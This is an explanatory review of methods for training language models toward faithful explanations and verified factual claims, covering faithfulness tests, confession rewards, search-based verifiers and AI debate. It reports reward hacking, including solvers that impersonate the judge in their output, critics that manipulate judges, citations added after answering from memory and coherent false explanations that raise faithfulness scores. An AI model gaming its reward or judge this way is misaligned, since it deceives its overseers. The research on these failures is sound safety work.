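Several research groups have devised tests that score faithfulness by interfering with the model. A developer could use these scores instead of a judge's opinion to choose preference pairs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about science and logic.

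They used five tests for training, four of which alter the explanation and record how much the probability of the original answer changes:

- *Early answering* cuts the explanation short and makes the model answer at once.
- *Adding a mistake* corrupts one of the steps and lets the model continue from there.
- *Filler tokens* replace the whole explanation with dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the explanation, which should leave the answer unchanged.

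In the first three tests, a large drop in probability counts as a sign of faithfulness because it means the answer depended on the written steps. The fifth test changes the model instead of the text. It trains the model to unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the explanation, then checks whether the answer changes. This tests more directly what the model used, but it takes about 20 minutes per example on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.04 seconds for early answering.

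For each question, the researchers sampled 40 explanations, scored them with one test, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. DPO on these pairs improved the score on the chosen test in 29 of 30 cases. It didn't harm accuracy on average. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on the science questions and hardly changed on the logic questions. So models can learn from these scores, though the gains were small, averaging about 0.02 on scores that run from −1 to 1 for most of the tests.

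Sun and colleagues then read the explanations that had improved most on the four text-based tests. Fifteen had improved on more than one test, usually because the reasoning now agreed better with the chosen answer, but four of the fifteen answers were wrong. One question was which of several wheels would stop a car soonest, and the model wrongly chose the one with wet brake pads both before and after training. Its original explanation was muddled and referred to dry pads. After training, it falsely claimed that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction, yet the early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The test worked as designed, because the answer now followed from the explanation. But the new explanation is worse for a reader who doesn't know about brakes, because a coherent false reason is harder to spot than a muddled one.

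Other gains appeared on only one test. One question asked how we can see that animals inherit the colour of their fur. The model's original explanation gave the decisive point about inheritance before discussing the options, while the trained model discussed the options first. The early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. The paper's main text attributes such gains to less after-the-fact rationalisation, but the caption of its table of examples attributes them to rationalisation. The score fits both readings, because a model can do well on this test by leaving the decisive point until late in the explanation, whether or not it had already settled on the answer.

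The tests also gave conflicting results. Training on one of the four text-based tests improved the score on another in only 96 of 144 cases. Training on the added-mistakes test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the first test rewards sensitivity to changes in the text and the second rewards stability. Training on the unlearning test worked best, improving the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for faithfulness, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare with. They measured how far the tests agree, not whether any of them is valid.

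Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They study simpler explanations that list or weight the features behind a decision, and they prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are easy to illustrate with a loan. Suppose a model rejects any applicant who has both high debt and missed payments, and also any applicant who has both a low income and a short job history. One applicant has all four problems, and there are two candidate explanations for the rejection:

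| Explanation | Rejected on these features alone? | Rejected without these features? |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and missed payments | yes | yes |
| High debt and low income | no | no |

*Sufficiency* measures whether the listed features are enough to produce the decision, so it scores the explanation with debt and missed payments higher. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the decision depends on the listed features, so it scores the one with debt and low income higher, because removing those two features blocks both routes to rejection. Neither measure is mistaken, since an explanation can be understood as a claim about what was enough or what was needed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the developer has to justify the choice between them by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

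Developers therefore cannot yet reward faithfulness directly in preference training. They have to choose a test for it, and the model will learn to do well on that test.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

A more modest test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on related questions. This doesn't require perfect access to the model's reasoning, and the predictions are easy to check. In Math Book, an explanation that only multiplies 16 by 17 suggests that the model would still get 272 without the book. Such predictions are too optimistic on average, since accuracy falls from 75% to 56% without the solution, but they are right for most of the problems. So an explanation can leave out an important influence and still be informative.

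A developer could therefore reward explanations that lead to correct predictions of the model's answers to other prompts. Identical texts with different causes could then receive different rewards. But this would not teach factual correctness. If a model consistently believes that Viking warriors wore horned helmets, an explanation that states this belief will lead to correct predictions even though the belief is false.

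Another approach is to train the model on approximately faithful explanations before preference training begins. Ferreira and colleagues describe a parallel project by Turpin and others (2025), who used a causal test to find out when a model had relied on a cue and then trained it to mention the cue. Sun and colleagues describe a related method, FRIT, that trains on explanations in which altering the steps changes the answer. Ferreira and colleagues warn that later preference training could undo such work if it doesn't check for faithfulness. That seems right, because a reward model that gives lower scores to admissions of relying on a cue would still do so whatever habits the model started with. Ferreira and colleagues also think the benefits of training before and during the preference stage might add up.

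### A separate reward for honest reports

If the joint score penalizes admissions, a developer can score them separately. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers, they ask it for a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations that included invented facts and attempts to game a reward. When the model had misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved the confessions' honesty.

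Extending the Math Book illustration shows the advantage of scoring the answer and the report separately. Suppose a judge catches a concealed use of the book with probability q and penalises it by p, the same as an open one. Under a joint score, concealment earns 1 − q·p on average and an admission earns 1 − p, so concealment earns more unless the judge catches every case (q = 1). With a separate reward of 1 for a report that the judge accepts as honest, a true admission earns 1 and a false denial earns 1 − q on average, so admission earns more whenever q is above zero. Even if the judge catches only one false denial in ten, the model does better by being honest, because admitting that it used the book no longer lowers its reward for the answer.

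But the judge needs some evidence beyond the wording of the report. Without it, the judge accepts admissions at one rate and denials at another, whether or not the model used the book. A model that maximises reward will then always give whichever report the judge accepts more often, so its reports contain no information. Honesty maximises reward only if the judge accepts admissions more often than denials when the model used the book, and denials more often than admissions when it didn't. Otherwise the model may learn to confess to things it hasn't done. In Math Book, the evidence could come from a test that removes the solution from the prompt. In a programming task, it could come from a log of the model's actions.

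Factual claims are harder. To reward honest reports about a date of birth, a developer needs to know either whether the date is right or whether the model was unsure of it. Repeated sampling can give some evidence of uncertainty, but not if the model has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time. In that case, a model that explains its answer faithfully will say it remembered the date, and a model that confesses honestly will report nothing wrong.

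## Training on claims that have been checked

A developer needs evidence from outside the model to find out that a date the model recalls is wrong. In training on checked claims, a verifier supplies this evidence. In 2023, Tian and colleagues scored biographies against Wikipedia and turned the scores into DPO pairs. Since 2025, researchers have also run web searches during training, so the verifier scores the current model's output rather than an earlier version's.

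### From a response to a reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer open-ended questions whose answers contain dozens of claims. Another Meta model wrote 7,000 training questions. On 3,000 of them, the model learned to reason before answering by imitating the most accurate of ten responses. On the other 4,000, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four responses to a question, each response received a score, and training made the model more likely to write the ones that beat the group's average.

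The scores come from VeriScore, an existing method for checking long texts:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, splits the response into claims that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. A program searches Google for evidence on the claims.
3. Llama 3.3 70B reads the results and decides whether they support each claim.

The original software took about two minutes per response. Running the steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds, which is fast enough for training. If a response makes T claims and the search results support F of them, its reward is

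R = F / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

The first term is close to the share of supported claims. The second rewards the number of supported claims, with diminishing returns. W is 1 if the original Llama 3.1 8B, after writing its own answer, judges the new one better overall, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights, and a response in the wrong format gets −1.

A model rewarded only for the share of supported claims could get the top score by making one safe claim and stopping. The researchers put the 1 in T + 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages this shortcut, because one supported claim out of one scores 0.5 and 30 out of 30 score 0.97. The λ term also encourages detail. W discourages correct but off-topic claims. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said he was an immigration attorney, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

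The table shows averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the response to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
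| Share + W (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Even with the first term alone, the trained model made more supported claims than the original. Its answers got worse because they drifted off the question, and adding the detail term increased the drift. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the version without a detail term (λ = 0) as their main model. For comparison, they trained a DPO model on pairs built with the same verifier. It had nearly the same share of supported claims as the main model (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%.

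The gains were large on difficult questions, but many errors remained. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half still lacked support. The model couldn't search while answering, so it had to rely on what it already knew.

The researchers also used VeriScore to grade the final results, with different models extracting and judging the claims. This guards against the quirks of one model but not against mistakes in the method or the search results. The researchers did not have people check the answers, because that costs an estimated $4 per response.

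To train on checked claims, a developer needs a verifier whose errors don't come from the model or its raters, and an estimate of how often that verifier errs. The responses in a pair should differ mainly in whether they are true, with length controlled, and abstaining should earn some credit. The model also has to answer the question correctly at least some of the time.

### Who supplies the labels

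A developer can also use verdicts to repair raters' existing preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called F-DPO. In the paper's example, a rater prefers a confident answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to a plain answer that names Canberra. F-DPO labels each response as factual or hallucinated, and if the winner is hallucinated and the loser is factual, it swaps them. Pairs with equal labels keep the rater's choice.

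F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs with a factual winner and a hallucinated loser. Let g be the amount by which training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. Ordinary DPO uses −log σ(β·g), and F-DPO uses

loss = −log σ(β·(g − M))

where M is a lead that the factual response has to reach. The researchers set M to 100. If β is 0.1 and g has reached 30, ordinary DPO pushes the two responses apart with only 5% of its maximum strength, while F-DPO still pushes with more than 99%.

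They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 45,000 pairs, some of which contained false responses that a language model had written for the purpose. The table shows the share of answers with noticeable factual errors for four of the models.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
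| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less accurate. F-DPO produced a more accurate model than ordinary DPO in all seven cases, and it improved on the original model in all but Gemma 2 2B.

However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training labels and scored the results, so any misconception it had would go unnoticed in both. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and found that its scores agreed well with human annotations on a sample (a correlation of 0.8). Their result on TruthfulQA is better evidence because that benchmark has its own answer key. On the benchmark's single-answer questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

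Relabelling transfers the need for competence from the rater to the labeller. Suppose one response in a pair is true and the other false. The labeller classifies each response correctly with probability v, making independent errors, and raters choose the true response with probability c. The pair ends up in the right order if both labels are correct, and keeps the rater's order if exactly one is. The true response therefore wins with probability

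v² + 2v(1 − v)·c

If the labeller is right 90% of the time (v = 90%), 88% of pairs end up in the right order even when raters are right only 40% of the time. But if v is 40%, because the labeller holds a common misconception, raters who were right 70% of the time end up with only 50% of pairs in the right order. Wrong labels have overridden some of their correct judgments. A model that labels responses from memory can hold such a misconception as easily as a crowd can, so labels are safer when they come from documents or an answer key.

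### A verifier that is often wrong

A verifier can be wrong about most of the individual claims it flags and still produce useful preference pairs. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize patients' hospital stays from their records. Their verifier, a small medical model trained on clinicians' labels, classified each claim as supported by the records, contradicted by them or not addressed.

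When the verifier confidently flagged a claim as contradicted, it was right only 29% of the time, and it caught only 18% of the contradicted claims. But only about 8% of all claims were contradicted, so a flagged claim was 3.6 times as likely to be contradicted as the average claim. These figures imply that the verifier wrongly flagged about 3.8% of the other claims. A summary with 18 claims would therefore get 0.7 flags on average if none were contradicted, and 1.4 if five were. The number of flags can thus help compare summaries, even though most individual flags are wrong.

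The researchers generated eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts and kept a pair only when one summary was clearly better by the verifier's totals. The winner could contain at most one flagged claim, and the loser had to contain at least one. This produced 1,513 pairs for DPO.

On 20 new patients, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the verifier used in training, and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Two researchers who work on medical text compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. In their 100 judgements of factual accuracy, they preferred the trained model 56 times and the original 18 times. On records from 1,000 other patients, the share of contradicted claims fell by about one percentage point on both measures, to 0.9% according to the training verifier and 10.2% according to GPT-4o.

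A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct such figures. If the verifier flags 5% of claims, the true share of contradicted claims is about (0.05 − 0.038) / (0.18 − 0.038), or 8%. This correction works only while the error rates stay the same, so the developer has to measure them again on the trained model's output, as with human raters. Adding up flags also doesn't cancel systematic errors, such as always misreading the same kind of claim.

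### Pairs that differ only in truth

Two responses to the same question usually differ in length, tone and choice of facts, and preference training can pick up on any of these differences. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*EAVer*, 2026) eliminated them when they trained a verifier. EAVer reads a question and a response, groups related claims, searches for evidence when it's unsure, writes short notes on what it finds and gives a verdict on each claim.

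The researchers looked for cases in which EAVer had found enough evidence but still given a wrong verdict. They copied the entire record of each check and corrected only the verdicts, so the preferred and rejected versions had the same claims, searches and notes. This gave 794 pairs. The correction changed "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 of them and "unsupported" to "supported" in the other 389. The researchers computed the DPO loss only on the words that stated the verdict.

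Using both directions matters because a verifier could satisfy the 405 pairs by becoming more suspicious of every claim. The other 389 pairs penalize that, so a general change in suspicion gains almost nothing. After this training, one version of EAVer accepted 34.2% of unsupported claims, down from 38.5%, and its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 71.8 to 72.3. The gain is modest, but the training used fewer than 800 pairs.

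Isolating truth is harder in ordinary prose, since changing a fact often changes the surrounding sentences. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, came close by pairing summaries to which a model assigned almost equal probability, which usually differ by only a few words. They scored both summaries with two imperfect automatic measures of groundedness and kept the pair only if the measures agreed on which was better. They conclude that similar pairs work better than dissimilar ones if the labels are accurate enough. However, if both measures miss the same kind of error, requiring them to agree won't catch it.

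### Length, coverage and abstaining

Verdicts alone tend to favour shorter responses, which have fewer claims that can fail. Liu and colleagues therefore required the two summaries in a pair to differ by at most six claims, and penalized repetition. Without these controls, the summaries in a pair differed more in contradicted claims by the verifier's count, but the preferred summary was shorter by 1.6 claims on average. Models trained without the controls repeated themselves five times as often as models trained with them. GPT-4o found 8.6% of their claims contradicted, compared with 7.4% with the controls, and also counted fewer supported claims.

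Other scores have different shortcuts. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain answers to exam questions in biology, medicine and law. One of the scores measured whether the explanation logically implied the right answer, and training on it alone encouraged short texts that repeated the answer. Training only on a second model's quality ratings brought back a preference for length. Training on the average or product of the two scores improved the implication score in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. In one of the other four, it fell from 0.20 to 0.18, so combining the scores reduces the problem but does not remove it.

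Controls on length can also push too far the other way, since a model that doesn't know something should say less. The reward used for Llama 3.1 8B contains a rule for this that the researchers don't spell out. Suppose a response has F supported claims out of T, and the model could add one more that has a probability p of being supported. On average, the first term of the reward changes from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is higher only if

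p > F / (T + 1)

If 20 of 29 claims are supported, adding another claim raises the reward only if that claim is at least 67% likely to be supported. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers this threshold to about 58%. This fits the ablation, in which raising the detail weight from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of unsupported claims from 12.8 to 17.0.

The rule fails when the model knows nothing about a question, because a response with no claims and a response whose claims are all false both get zero for the first two terms. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore does better on average than "I don't know". *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, TruthRL, that explicitly rewards models for recognising the limits of their knowledge. A simple version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −w for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average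 than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above w / (1 + w), which is 50% for w = 1 and 75% for w = 3. In preference pairs, "I don't know" should likewise rank below a true answer and above a false one.

### Correct answers within reach

A verifier can choose the better of two answers, but it can't choose a right answer that the model never gives. Suppose the model is right with probability p and the developer samples k answers to a question. The developer can form a pair only if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong, which happens with probability

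1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

This formula comes from Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DIAG*, a study of preference training on mathematics problems.

| Chance that an answer is right (p) | Usable pair with k = 8 | Usable pair with k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a question that the model gets right 98% of the time also gives a usable pair only 15% of the time with eight samples. That matters less, because the model has little left to learn from such a question.

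More sampling helps when p, the chance that a sampled answer is right, is low, but it makes the results depend more on the verifier's accuracy. If a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and p is 2%, only about 28% of the answers it passes are right.

DIAG changes the questions instead of drawing more samples. When the student model gets a problem wrong, a stronger model reads its working and writes a new problem that tests the same mistake. For instance, one student did not account for how common each possibility was before the evidence came in, so the next problem made one possibility extremely rare. Over ten rounds, the share of questions that gave a usable pair rose from about 59% to 83%. With fixed sets of questions, it fell to about 55%. In the main experiment, one student's average score across eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 52.8%, compared with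 50.9% when the stronger model had written all the problems in advance.

The researchers say it's unclear whether this works in domains without automatic checks. Facts also differ from mathematics because practising on related questions doesn't teach a model a date it never learned. Lin and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both found that supplying the missing fact in the preferred response made models less accurate.

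Usable preference pairs are easier to get from long responses. Two biographies can differ in their share of supported claims even if neither gives the right date of birth. But training on them can only teach the model to leave the wrong date out.

### Sources that are silent or wrong

Most of these verifiers judge only groundedness, and even this takes careful design when the model chooses its own documents. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to search medical guidelines and research abstracts, list its evidence with citations and answer exam questions. When they rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims whose citation was missing or didn't support them rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model often answered from memory and attached citations afterwards.

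The researchers then gave credit for a right answer only if the cited passages supported every claim in the evidence list. The share of badly cited claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. The researchers also penalized extra searches, because a model that cites many passages for each claim is more likely to include one that happens to support it.

A well-supported answer can still be wrong. Tamo and colleagues trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records, with one reward for groundedness and another for matching the recorded diagnosis. They call a wrong diagnosis a "grounded error" if the evidence supports its reasoning. About a third of the diagnoses by a 3-billion-parameter model without this training were grounded errors, based on the shares they publish for the other categories. A verifier that checks only groundedness would approve all of them. Training on both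 rewards raised the share of diagnoses that were both right and well supported from 31.8% to 61.6%, but it required the recorded diagnoses as an answer key.

A claim can be true even if the available sources don't mention it. The reward for Llama 3.1 8B treats claims that the search results don't support the same as claims they refute. It therefore penalises a true but undocumented statement about a little-known person as much as an invented one, and training may favour well-documented subjects. Liu and colleagues subtract 3 points from the total for a claim that the records contradict, but only 0.5 for one that the records don't address. "Creatinine improved after fluids" loses 0.5 points if the records mention the fluids and some creatinine values but don't show an improvement.

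Sources can also repeat a popular error. Many web pages could say that Viking warriors wore horned helmets, and a verifier that trusted them would accept the claim. The model has probably learned the same misconception from similar pages in pre-training, so a web search is not a fully independent check on the model. More reliable sources reduce this risk, but someone has to identify them.

Some claims, such as a forecast of next year's unemployment rate or a new explanation for a disease, may be true even though no source yet confirms or refutes them. Training can't use a verdict on the forecast until the outcome is known. If the verifier marks such claims as unsupported, the model learns to avoid them even when they are reasonable.

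### Verifiers need competence too

A verifier's task is easier when it has evidence to read, but it still has to search well and understand what it finds. On a test set built from an earlier fact-checking project, Qwen3-8B accepted 89% of the unsupported claims before training and without search. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, accepted 69% without search. Zheng and colleagues built EAVer by training Qwen3-8B to search, using 1,447 worked examples. EAVer accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in the same set and 36% in a second set labelled by people. This is a large improvement, but a model trained against EAVer could still get more than a third of its unsupported claims approved.

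EAVer was least accurate on claims it had medium confidence about. It judged 67% of those correctly, compared with 80% of low-confidence claims and 85% of high-confidence claims. The researchers suggest that medium-confidence claims can seem deceptively familiar. For example, when checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, EAVer may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and confuse the years. Claims with unusual names or technical terms lead to more precise searches.

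A judge that solves the problem first and compares the answer with its own must also be competent in the subject. A verifier that reads documents needs less knowledge of it, but still some. Someone without legal training can find the right section of a shipping statute and still misunderstand an exception in it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without depending on judgement in this way. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In the earlier formula for approval, the false-positive rate is therefore close to zero, and training can't raise it by making the proofs more persuasive.

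OpenAI (2026), in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to OpenAI, the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Readers of those results, like raters, have to decide whether a complete argument works. When a manuscript has a formal proof, readers need to trust its author much less, even if the author is a model that knows more mathematics than they do.

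A formal proof proves only the statement that the author formalized. A theorem about every number that is both greater than and less than zero is easy to prove but useless, because no such numbers exist. A model rewarded for proofs that pass could therefore gain by choosing a formal statement that is easier than the original problem. Someone who understands the problem still has to confirm that the formal statement matches it, although reading one statement takes far less work than checking a long proof.

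A rejected proof is weaker evidence, since the theorem may be true and the attempt incomplete. The usable-pair formula limits training here too, because if a model never finds a valid proof, the developer has no winner to pair with its failures. A proof checker also can't verify most factual claims. A person's date of birth, for example, doesn't follow from axioms and has to be checked against a record.

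## Debate as help for a judge who cannot check alone

Most factual claims cannot be checked automatically, as a formal proof can, and a judge may lack the expertise to understand the relevant documents. In a debate, one model proposes an answer and a second model does part of the checking by looking for errors in it. The judge only has to decide which argument is stronger.

### A game in which lying should lose

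*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The models choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because each model gains by supplying facts that hurt the other's case.

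Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how little work the judge may have to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob makes her give separate counts for the numbers below 500 and the rest. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 170, at least one is false. Bob picks a false one and makes her split that range in the same way. After about ten halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers up to a billion, it takes about 30 halvings.

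The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. The assumption holds for the primes because Bob knows which half of Alice's count is false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another failure, the obfuscated argument, in which the honest side can only guess where the flaw is. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a random challenge finds it 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge checks a sound step and may side with the liar.

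Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, and 74.4% without that rule. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had some evidence it could trust.

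### Judges who cannot read the source

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in earlier text experiments, one- and two-turn debates about reading questions did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results with language models as debaters. They used QuALITY, the reading dataset from the experiments with hurried raters, but their judges never saw the story. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo that had the text debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those. For comparison, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and the right answer otherwise.

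| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge with the full story scored 92.5%. Debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between guessing and that score, and the adviser closed about 13%.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most convincing. This made the judge less accurate when it heard from an adviser, but more accurate when it heard a debate. A wrong adviser who argues better fools more judges, much as RLHF-trained models fooled hurried raters. In the debates both sides improved, but the side with the right answer improved more.

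These gains depend on the quotation tool. The researchers note that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. The judges could also reason about as well as the debaters, so they lacked only information. The single adviser was a weak baseline because it had to defend answers it might not have chosen.

### Judges who see everything but reason less well

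A rater who cannot follow a proof has a different problem, since the evidence is already in front of them. Kenton and others (2024) tested debate with weak models judging stronger ones in mathematics, programming, logic and tasks with images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller in that study, and weak or absent when nothing was hidden from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise reports that debate without hidden information did not do significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. Part of the gain in the reading experiments therefore probably came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked.

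Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. Here the single adviser defended its own solution, which makes the comparison fairer. The last column gives the change in the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions.

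| Strong model / judge | Task | Solves the task alone | Debate against one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

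In the first three pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. With a simpler prompt, the improvement in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. The last two changes could be due to chance.

The gap in solving ability between the two models doesn't explain the pattern, because it is almost the same for the first Qwen pair (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pair (8.7). Elasky and colleagues point to two other conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of summarizing them as testimony. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when it was given a critique. Because both conditions failed together, five pairings can't show which matters more. Removing the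 rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique supplied most of the benefit.

A small calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the judge can't assess an answer at all and goes by the objection alone. The critic objects to every answer, and it finds a sound objection to a share d of the wrong ones. The judge accepts a sound objection with probability a and an unsound one with probability b, and rejects the answer whenever it accepts the objection. It then approves right answers at the rate 1 − b, and wrong ones at the rate 1 − d·a − (1 − d)·b. The difference between the two rates is

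d · (a − b)

In the earlier formula for approval, this difference is how much each extra point of correctness raises approval. If d is 70%, a is 80% and b is 30%, it is 0.35, slightly better than the 0.3 for the hurried raters in that example. It is zero for a judge who believes every objection or ignores them all. The judge has to tell sound objections from unsound ones, but doesn't have to know the answer.

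### Debate as the training signal

All these experiments used debate to judge answers without training a model on the verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first gain in a judge's accuracy from training the debaters, after an earlier attempt found none. The more relevant question for preference training is whether the verdicts can also train a model to answer better.

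Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. For each problem, the model wrote a solution and then, acting as critic, a short critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

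| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Solver's answer checked against the correct one | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference in accuracy between using the judge alone and using an answer key. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics make it look more certain than it is. After accuracy peaked, it fell when the judge worked alone, even as the judge's approval kept rising, but it stayed near its peak when the judge had a critic. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its gains is more useful than the two points suggest.

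The solver's tricks explain much of the decline. Without a critic, it learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions, as in ordinary preference training. The solver learned to exploit that judge even faster, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness.

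A critic can also exploit the judge. When the researchers set no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored rejections, and late in training it rarely confirmed them. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to manipulate the judge unless the developer restricts it.

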